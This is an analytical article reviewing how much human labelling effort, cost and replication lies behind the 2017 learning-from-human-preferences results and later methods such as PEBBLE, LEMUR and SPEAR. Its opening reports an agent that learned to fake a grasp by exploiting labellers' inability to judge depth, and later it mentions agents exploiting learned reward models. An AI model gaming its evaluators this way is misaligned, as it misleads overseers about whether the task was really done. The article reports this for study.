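The robot hand in OpenAI's post, which only appeared to grasp an object, moved in three dimensions. Every point along a camera's line of sight lands on the same spot in the image, so a hand anywhere between the camera and the object looks as if it is touching the object. Only a small part of that range allows a grasp, but labellers who could not tell real grasps from apparent ones rewarded both equally.

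Unlike the endless Pong rally, the faked grasp was behaviour that people had judged and approved. A reward model that predicted their answers perfectly could therefore still lead the agent to fake a grasp. OpenAI's remedy was to add white lines that helped the labellers judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

Somebody had to notice that the hand was empty before the problem could be fixed. OpenAI didn't report in its post how the researchers found out, how many labels the task took or how often the hand grasped the object afterwards, and the grasping task does not appear in the paper. With a hand and a single object, a look from another angle would show whether the hand was holding it. It is harder to know what to add to the scene when nobody suspects a problem.

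AI models that judge video can make the same kind of mistake. Sadikoglu and colleagues gave three of them videos from three camera angles and facts from the simulator, then asked them to rate how well each robot's posture and leg coordination matched the request. For the Go2's trot, one method's robot received an average rating of 3.94 out of 5, although its accuracy score was 0%.

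## What did an hour of human time buy?

The hour in the abstract of the 2017 paper refers to the three behaviours that had no score: the backflip, the one-legged run and the car that keeps level with traffic. For the benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues give a range of 15 minutes to five hours in their introduction and 30 minutes to five hours in their results section. All of these figures count only the time people spent choosing between clips. By that measure, most of them are accurate, provided the labellers worked quickly.

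### Checking the hours

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. Ibarz and colleagues later converted labels to hours at 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. The table applies both rates to the 2017 label counts.

| Runs | Labels | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds | At 750 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot benchmarks | 700 | 35 min | 58 min | 56 min |
| Atari benchmarks | 5,500 | 4.6 h | 7.6 h | 7.3 h |
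| Backflip | 900 | 45 min | 75 min | 72 min |
| One-legged run | 800 | 40 min | 67 min | 64 min |
| Keeping level in Enduro | 1,300 | 65 min | 108 min | 104 min |

The five-hour figure for Atari holds only at the fast end of the range, since 5,500 answers in five hours is one every 3.3 seconds. At the 2018 rate, the same labels would take a full working day. The backflip took less than an hour, so the labeller averaged under 4 seconds per answer, which is plausible for an author who knew what to look for. The paper gives no separate time for the Enduro behaviour, but 1,300 answers probably took somewhat more than an hour.

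The fifteen minutes in the introduction is harder to explain. At 3 seconds per label, a person could give 300 labels in that time, but every robot run with human labels used 700. The figure may be an estimate for the smallest oracle runs, whose 350 labels would have taken a person about 17 minutes. The 30 minutes in the results section is a safer figure for the low end of the range.

OpenAI described the backflip as needing about 900 bits of feedback. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the labels amount to at most about 113 bytes, roughly a sentence of plain text. That is impressively little to specify a backflip, but it also means that an hour of a person's attention produces very little information. Ibarz and colleagues listed this as a weakness of the method, estimating "a few hundred bits per hour per human".

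Their remedy was to add demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations lasted from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. However, the runs without demonstrations used only oracle labels, so the time saved was calculated, not measured. The calculation also leaves out the time the demonstrator spent practising to become an expert.

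### What share of the behaviour did people see?

In an Atari run with 5,500 labels, people saw 11,000 clips of 25 steps each. If no clips overlapped, they saw 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%. In the 2018 runs with 6,800 labels, they saw at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68%. Both percentages fit the paper's claim of "less than 1%".

The backflip is a borderline case. Its 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, about 1.1% of the roughly 70 hours of total experience OpenAI reported for the robot. The true share could be above or below 1%, because the 70 hours is rounded and some clips may have overlapped.

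In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues gave a much lower figure, around 0.1%. At that share, an Atari run would have used only 1,000 labels and the backflip about 84. They didn't say which runs the figure describes, but it is too low for both of these.

A share of 0.1% would match another claim in the paper, that a separate reward model reduces "interaction complexity by roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 1,000. Christiano and colleagues did not show how they got this number, and the answer depends on what one counts:

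- An ordinary agent receives a reward at each of its 50 million steps, whereas people gave 5,500 answers. That is a reduction of about 9,000 times.
- Fifty million steps last about 926 hours at normal speed, and the labelled clips last about 5 hours. That is a reduction of about 180 times.

The two differ by three orders of magnitude. The second comparison is more useful to someone who has to pay a labeller. Watching everything would take one person 23 weeks of full-time work, so even cutting that time by a factor of 180 makes an impractical method practical.

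The percentage is a poor measure of human effort, though, because it also depends on how much experience the agent trains on. If an agent trained for twice as long on the same labels, the percentage would halve, but people would have spent just as long labelling. An algorithm that learned the same behaviour from the same labels and less experience would raise the percentage, even though it would be more efficient.

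### The case for diminishing returns

Christiano and colleagues also estimated what an Atari run cost. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card rented for about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so computing cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. From this they concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

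Labels account for $36 of the $61 total cost of a run, so halving the labels would save $18, or 30%. Even if labels were free, computing would still cost $25. Before this work, human time would have been by far the largest cost, and reducing it would have reduced the total almost in proportion.

This reasoning holds for a simulated game and a labeller paid the minimum wage, but it depends heavily on both conditions. At that wage and 750 labels an hour, 5,500 labels would cost $53, about twice as much as the computing. If the task needed a specialist at, say, $100 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $500, and the total cost would again depend mainly on the number of labels.

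Leike and colleagues, three of the paper's own authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in DeepMind's post. They said the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems. The two statements are consistent if the paper's conclusion applies only when both the simulation and the human labour are cheap.

On a physical robot, running time may be a bigger obstacle than the labels. The simulator produced the backflip's 70 hours of experience much faster than real time. A real robot would need almost three days of continuous operation, with someone to pick it up after each fall.

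### Work outside the count

The published hours leave out a good deal of work, some of it minor. Atari contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, which adds less than 2% to a five-hour job, or somewhat more if several contractors shared a run. The server also sometimes ran out of clips. Contractors were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page when this happened, or to send a message if the wait lasted more than a couple of minutes.

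"Can't tell" answers could matter more, because they take time and produce no label. The instructions for Pendulum warned of "a lot" of them, but the paper doesn't report how common they were. If people could judge only 53% of pairs, as in one of Mu and colleagues' tests, 700 labels would require about 1,300 answers.

The hour also excludes the researchers' own time. They had to decide what counted as good behaviour in each task and put it into words, and on Ant those words apparently made the agent better. They also had to adjust the entropy bonus and design the reward model. Christiano and colleagues mentioned "early experiments" that led them to add several features to the basic method, but they didn't say how many there were, how many failed or how many human labels they used. Much of this work only has to be done once, and a second user could start from the finished system, so it would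 be unfair to count all of it toward the time spent on one backflip.

The comparison with OpenAI's hand-written reward function is also uneven, because the two hours for that function presumably included thinking about the task and trying out formulas, while the hour for the labels covers only the labelling. Someone training another agent can also reuse the formula with no more human time, but may need new labels for a learned reward. The figures show that labelling was competitive with programming, but not that it took half as long.

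Human time here means only the time spent working, excluding any waiting in between. One person supervising a whole Atari run would have had to keep coming back to it for about a day.

### From 900 answers to 50

PEBBLE, the 2021 method from Lee and colleagues, needed only 50 human answers to teach a backflip. The 2017 run presumably used more than that while its robot was still untrained.

The table lists results from experiments in which people gave the labels. The times are estimates based on the 2017 rate of 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

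| Behaviour | Year | Human answers | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 2017 | 900 | 45–75 min |
| Hopper backflip | 2021 | 50 | 3–4 min |
| Cart swinging a pole | 2021 | 50 | 3–4 min |
| Four-legged robot waving a leg | 2021 | 200 | 10–17 min |
| Robot arm opening a window | 2025 | 400 | 20–33 min |
| Cheetah with two teachers | 2026 | 200 each | 10–17 min each |

These numbers don't form a steady downward trend, because the tasks and the help each method had both differ. Lee and colleagues reported only that their human experiments took at most an hour. Their counts may also be low partly because the labellers knew the method.

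PEBBLE's benchmark results used many more labels, all from an oracle. On three locomotion tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward with 1,400 labels. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, did not match its own baseline. This is better evidence of an improvement than the backflip, since the two methods were tested on the same tasks and each result averages ten runs. But on other robots, the 2017 agents nearly matched their baseline with 700 labels, half as many as PEBBLE used.

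In the window-opening test in *Residual Reward Models*, PEBBLE struggled even with 400 labels from volunteers, so its 50 answers can't be treated as a general rule. The paper's own method learned faster and succeeded more often because it started from a rough reward formula and used the labels to correct it. Part of the saving therefore came from information that somebody had already put into the formula.

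*LEMUR*, from July 2026, has the clearest recent measurement of human time. Two teachers with conflicting aims trained the Cheetah, one favouring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs in eight sessions of 25, and the agents trained for 60,000 steps between sessions. This took each teacher less than 30 minutes, an average of less than 9 seconds per comparison. The resulting policies moved in visibly different ways, from long bounding strides to a low crouch.

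The teachers were again the authors, and they described the test as a proof of concept. The scores in *LEMUR*'s main experiments come from scripted teachers, with a default of 3,900 queries each. At 9 seconds per answer, a person would need almost ten hours to answer that many. In a separate test, 260 scripted queries per teacher were enough for adequate behaviour, though more queries gave better results. The half-hour is therefore a realistic estimate of the human time needed to produce a recognisable style of movement, but the best scores required far more labels.

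The number of queries can be much lower when people are only choosing how a capable robot should do its job. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), each participant answered six queries per task about pairs of robot trajectories. One consideration was whether to cross grass, which was possible but might use more energy. Six answers can help settle a trade-off like that, which is a much smaller question than how to move three joints to produce a backflip.

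### Minutes instead of answers

Comparing methods by the number of answers assumes that all answers take equal effort. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for which this is clearly wrong. A person chooses between two clips of a simulated racing car and can add a reason, such as the other car driving onto the grass. In one setting, the preferred clip gets a weight of 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. An answer with a reason gives more information than a plain choice, but presumably takes longer.

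Their method also removes the wait for an agent to improve between rounds of questions. The user first drives for a few minutes in a simulator learned from old recordings, crashes included, and the system draws all the clips from those drives. Later labels can't correct the reward model, but clips of deliberately varied driving should cover more situations than clips of an untrained agent. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the burden on users as well as the car's performance and safety.

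Few studies of people and robots measure human effort thoroughly. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which real people trained robots. Eight counted the pieces of feedback, the most common measure of the feedback itself, and only five measured mental load. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

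### Letting a model answer

The largest recent savings come from giving most of the questions to an AI model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that scores how well an image matches a written instruction such as "open the door". The system turns the scores for the images in two clips into an unreliable label, then compares that label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree, reverses it if they disagree strongly, and sends only the cases in between to an oracle, which in this paper can mean a person or a larger AI model.

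On simulated robot-arm tasks, this matched PEBBLE's performance with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels. Reusing the adapted small model on related tasks brought the total saving to between 75% and 90%. The time a person spends labeling might fall by less than the number of labels, because the system answers the easy questions itself and the remaining ones are probably slower to judge and more likely to end in "can't tell".

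In *SPEAR*, from October 2026, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, gives all the preference labels. The method succeeded in about 88% of attempts on average across six simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 65% for the best earlier method of this kind. Success rates ranged from 58% for pressing a button to 100% for closing a door.

*SPEAR* uses no human labels, but each query to the model takes computing time, and the model often gives no preference between clips that look alike. *SPEAR* therefore trains a small network to predict whether the model will give one, and favours pairs that are informative and likely to get an answer. With an earlier prompt, the model also tended to pick whichever clip came second, so the method now has it describe each clip separately before comparing them. The method learned three tasks on a physical robot, which the 2017 experiments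 did not attempt.

Language models use many more labels, and there is still plenty of room to reduce the number. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a language model as new choices came in, and selected queries using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a system trained on a fixed set of 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect that a million labels would eventually match a billion. The measured tenfold saving suggests that the diminishing returns of 2017 were specific to an experiment that cost only $61.

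## How many runs stand behind the results, and were they reproduced?

Every benchmark result with human labels in the 2017 paper comes from a single training run. Other researchers have since gotten the method to work and trained the Hopper to flip, but the most striking differences between human and oracle labels still seem to rest on those single runs.

Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs on each robot task for the baseline and for each number of oracle labels. For each Atari game, they averaged three runs instead of five. The ablations used the same counts, except for one BeamRider curve that averages two runs. They ran each of the fifteen tasks once with human labels. They did not report how many attempts the backflip and the other two new behaviours took.

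Repeating a run with human labels requires a fresh set of labels, because a second agent behaves differently from the first and so produces different clips. At the paper's own estimate of $61 per Atari run, two more human runs for each of the seven games would have cost only about $850 and taken 70 hours of labelling. An author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, so time may have been a tighter limit than money.

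### What a random seed changes

A training run depends on thousands of random choices, such as the starting weights of the networks and the actions the agent tries. The computer generates these choices from a starting number called the seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, five agents trained on a hovering task with the same seed had learning curves that coincided, while the curves of five agents with different seeds ended up far apart.

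In preference learning, chance affects the reward as well as the agent's training. An agent that happens to try different actions produces different clips, which lead to different labels and so to a different reward. A run with human labels also depends on who signed up to label and when. If it does better than the oracle runs, the cause could be human judgment, a lucky seed or an unusually careful contractor, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

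Three months after the preference paper, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured the effect of seeds on TRPO, the algorithm behind the 2017 robot results. They trained the Cheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average curves of the two groups differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Results that far apart would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference, yet only luck separated the groups. (The exact p-value deserves little weight, because the test covered whole learning curves and there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.)

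This affects even the results that average five runs. With 1,400 oracle labels, agents did slightly better than the baseline, and a difference that small between two five-run averages can come from the random seeds. Christiano and colleagues described the advantage as general across the robot tasks, which makes pure luck less likely, but they reported no statistical test.

The effect of seeds also varies by task. Henderson and colleagues estimated these scores for TRPO trained on the true reward:

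| Task | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,965 | 2,854 to 3,076 |
| Walker | 3,072 | 2,957 to 3,183 |
| Cheetah | 1,254.5 | 999 to 1,464 |
| Swimmer | 214 | 141 to 287 |

The interval extends about 4% either side of the average for Hopper and Walker, 19% for Cheetah and 34% for Swimmer. These are intervals for averages of five runs, and a single run would vary roughly twice as much. The spread is probably larger still with a learned reward, since Christiano and colleagues found that training with a learned reward was less stable.

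Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play per game. They summarised each algorithm by its median score across the games, and estimating that median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs in each, two repeats of the same experiment could differ by 20%. The 2017 Atari agents trained for 500 times as many steps, so the 20% figure does not apply directly to them, but their three runs are very few by this standard.

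These run counts were also normal for the field. Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were usual, largely because of the computing time required. Under the standard protocol, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

### Enduro, Ant, Q\*bert and Hopper

If it made no difference who gave the labels, the one human run and five oracle runs would be six draws from the same distribution, and the human run would rank first one time in six. On Ant, where human labels did clearly better, the ranking alone can't provide stronger evidence than that. The published oracle curve is an average, so it doesn't show whether the human run beat all five.

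Enduro is the most convincing of the three because of the size of the gap. The six oracle runs with 3,300 or 5,500 labels averaged about zero, while the human run reached a score comparable to DQN's. If the source of the labels made no difference, the human run would still have a one in seven chance of ranking first. But A2C also scored zero in Enduro in other researchers' tests, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain such a high score. There is also good reason to expect human labels to help, because the contractors gave credit for catching up with other cars.

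Q\*bert is the weakest case. One agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, while three agents trained with the same number of oracle labels averaged about 13,000 points. Even if the labels were equally good, the human run would come last by chance one time in four. It may have failed because people find short Q\*bert clips confusing, but that explanation is for a single failed run.

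Exceptions singled out from a list may also be due to chance. Even if human and oracle labels were equally good on all fifteen tasks, there would be about an even chance that at least one human run stood out by two standard deviations. The paper's general finding, that human labels usually do about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, is better supported because it draws on all fifteen human runs.

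The researchers attributed the irregular Hopper curve to one contractor who departed from the labelling schedule. This is plausible, because they could see when the labels arrived, and Henderson and colleagues' narrow interval for Hopper suggests that seeds alone rarely cause much variation there, at least with the true reward. A second run would have tested the explanation. Human runs have a source of variation that oracle runs lack, so they need more repetition, but in 2017 the researchers repeated them less.

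### Rahtz's reproduction

The most detailed independent reproduction attempt is by Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz used synthetic labels to train one agent to move a dot to the centre of a square and another to play Pong, and human labels to train an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro.

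The Enduro result repeats one of the three new behaviours from 2017 in a simplified game. Rahtz limited the game's length so that the weather never changed, because the original agent had performed worse when the background changed. The whole process took about two and a half hours. Labelling the first 500 pairs took about an hour, or 7 seconds per pair, while the 2017 contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds.

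Rahtz left out parts of the original design, including the ensemble, the selection of queries by disagreement, the gradual reduction in labelling rate and the allowance for random answers. The method still worked on the three tasks. Rahtz also noticed that the Pong reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic labels depended only on points. This informally supports the idea that a reward learned from an oracle can be better shaped than the true one.

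The project took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in rented computing, in addition to free use of a university cluster. Most of the work was debugging. One fault in how the program rescaled rewards and pixels took a couple of months to find, partly because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Later, Rahtz corrected a mistake in the reward model's dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. After the correction, the agent stopped learning, again with no visible change in the reward model's accuracy.

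Near the end, Rahtz reran settings that had already worked on the moving dot, the simplest task, and only one of the three new runs succeeded. At that success rate, an unreliable method could easily succeed in a single run, and a single failure like the one in Q\*bert would be unsurprising. The original system's success rate may differ from that of Rahtz's code on a toy task, but the 2017 paper doesn't report one for its human runs.

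Rahtz did not attempt any of the robot tasks, so the project did not test the backflip, the one-legged run or the result on Ant. It also did not test whether training on human labels beats training on the true reward at racing in Enduro, or compare human with oracle labels on any game.

### Other reproductions

OpenAI made the experiments easier to repeat by releasing *rl-teacher*, an open-source version of the system, which it announced in *Gathering human feedback*. The documentation includes videos of a Hopper doing a backflip, a Walker posing as a ballerina and a Cheetah tap-dancing, with the note "All videos are cherry-picked". The videos do not show how often the training worked, and they are not independent evidence because they came from the original team.

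Toloka, a company that sells crowdsourced labelling, independently trained the Hopper to do a backflip. Its tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, uses PPO in place of TRPO. Crowd workers had to get 80% of a set of practice questions right before they could label. The tutorial suggests asking three to five workers about each pair and taking the majority answer. This partly fills a gap left by the original backflip, which only the authors had labelled.

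The published code for Toloka's tutorial is set to collect 9,000 comparisons, ten times as many as in 2017. With three to five workers judging each pair, that means 27,000 to 45,000 answers. At the suggested rate of one or two cents for a page of five pairs, the workers would earn $54 to $180 in total. The tutorial shows the result of one run, gives no score or success rate, and does not establish that so many labels were necessary. Toloka also has a commercial interest in the method looking good.

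Two academic groups have taught the Hopper to flip with other versions of the method. Lee and colleagues (2021) did it with PEBBLE and 50 answers. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, taught it a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. That pace, about 2 seconds per preference, was possible because their interface lets a person compare groups of clips at once. Both results support the claim that the Hopper can learn to flip from human preferences, but they don't show how reliably the 2017 algorithm produces a flip.

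Reimplementations don't always match the original results. *DIY RLHF* describes a compact version that the software company AE Studio wrote for students. Its agent learned to balance a pole on a cart in under 30 minutes, including labelling. The Pong agent hit the ball in the bottom half of the screen but lost every point in the top half, and the Donkey Kong agent got stuck near the first ladder. The developers thought more training would have fixed both problems, but they stopped because the code was meant for teaching.

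The reimplementations with published scores mostly use oracles. The best known are the versions of the 2017 method that Lee and colleagues built to compare with PEBBLE and for their benchmark, B-Pref. Both use newer learning algorithms, so they test the general approach rather than the exact 2017 system. Differences between implementations of the same algorithm can affect scores as much as random seeds do. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on the Cheetah with the same network size and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

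| 2017 result | Independent repetition |
|---|---|
| Oracle labels can replace the true reward on simulated robots | Yes, with scores, using newer algorithms |
| Oracle labels are enough for Pong | Yes, by Rahtz |
| Human choices can teach the Hopper to flip | Yes, with other algorithms; the evidence is video |
| Human labels can teach an agent to keep level in Enduro | Yes, by Rahtz, with fixed weather |
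| Human labels beat the true reward in Enduro | Apparently none |
| Human labels beat oracle labels on Ant | Apparently none |
| Human labels fail in Q\*bert | None; later studies with other methods got better results |
| The Cheetah can learn to run on one leg | Apparently none |

The 2018 follow-up tested six of the same games with DQN, but three of its authors had also worked on the original paper.

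### Who gives the labels now?

Authors still label their own experiments, as they did for *LEMUR* in July 2026. *LEMUR* describes this as the practice in earlier work with real human feedback and cites the 2017 paper as an example. That is accurate for the backflip and the other new behaviours, but contractors labelled thirteen of the 2017 paper's fifteen benchmark tasks.

Using authors as labellers limits the evidence, and extra seeds cannot fix this. Ten runs labelled by the same expert would show how much luck affects training, but finding out how well other people would do requires several labellers.

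Some recent studies do recruit outsiders. Metcalf and colleagues (2024) recruited a large crowd and ran ten seeds per condition. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants in an ethics-approved study rated 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, and the researchers trained agents on 100 ratings drawn at random for each task. More often, researchers get feedback from a program for the main experiments and from people for a smaller check, as Kadokawa and colleagues did in 2025.

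The rating study also did not need new labels for every run. The researchers recorded all the clips beforehand, while training a separate agent, so they can reuse the same ratings with any number of seeds. However, nobody can correct the reward model once a new agent starts to exploit it.
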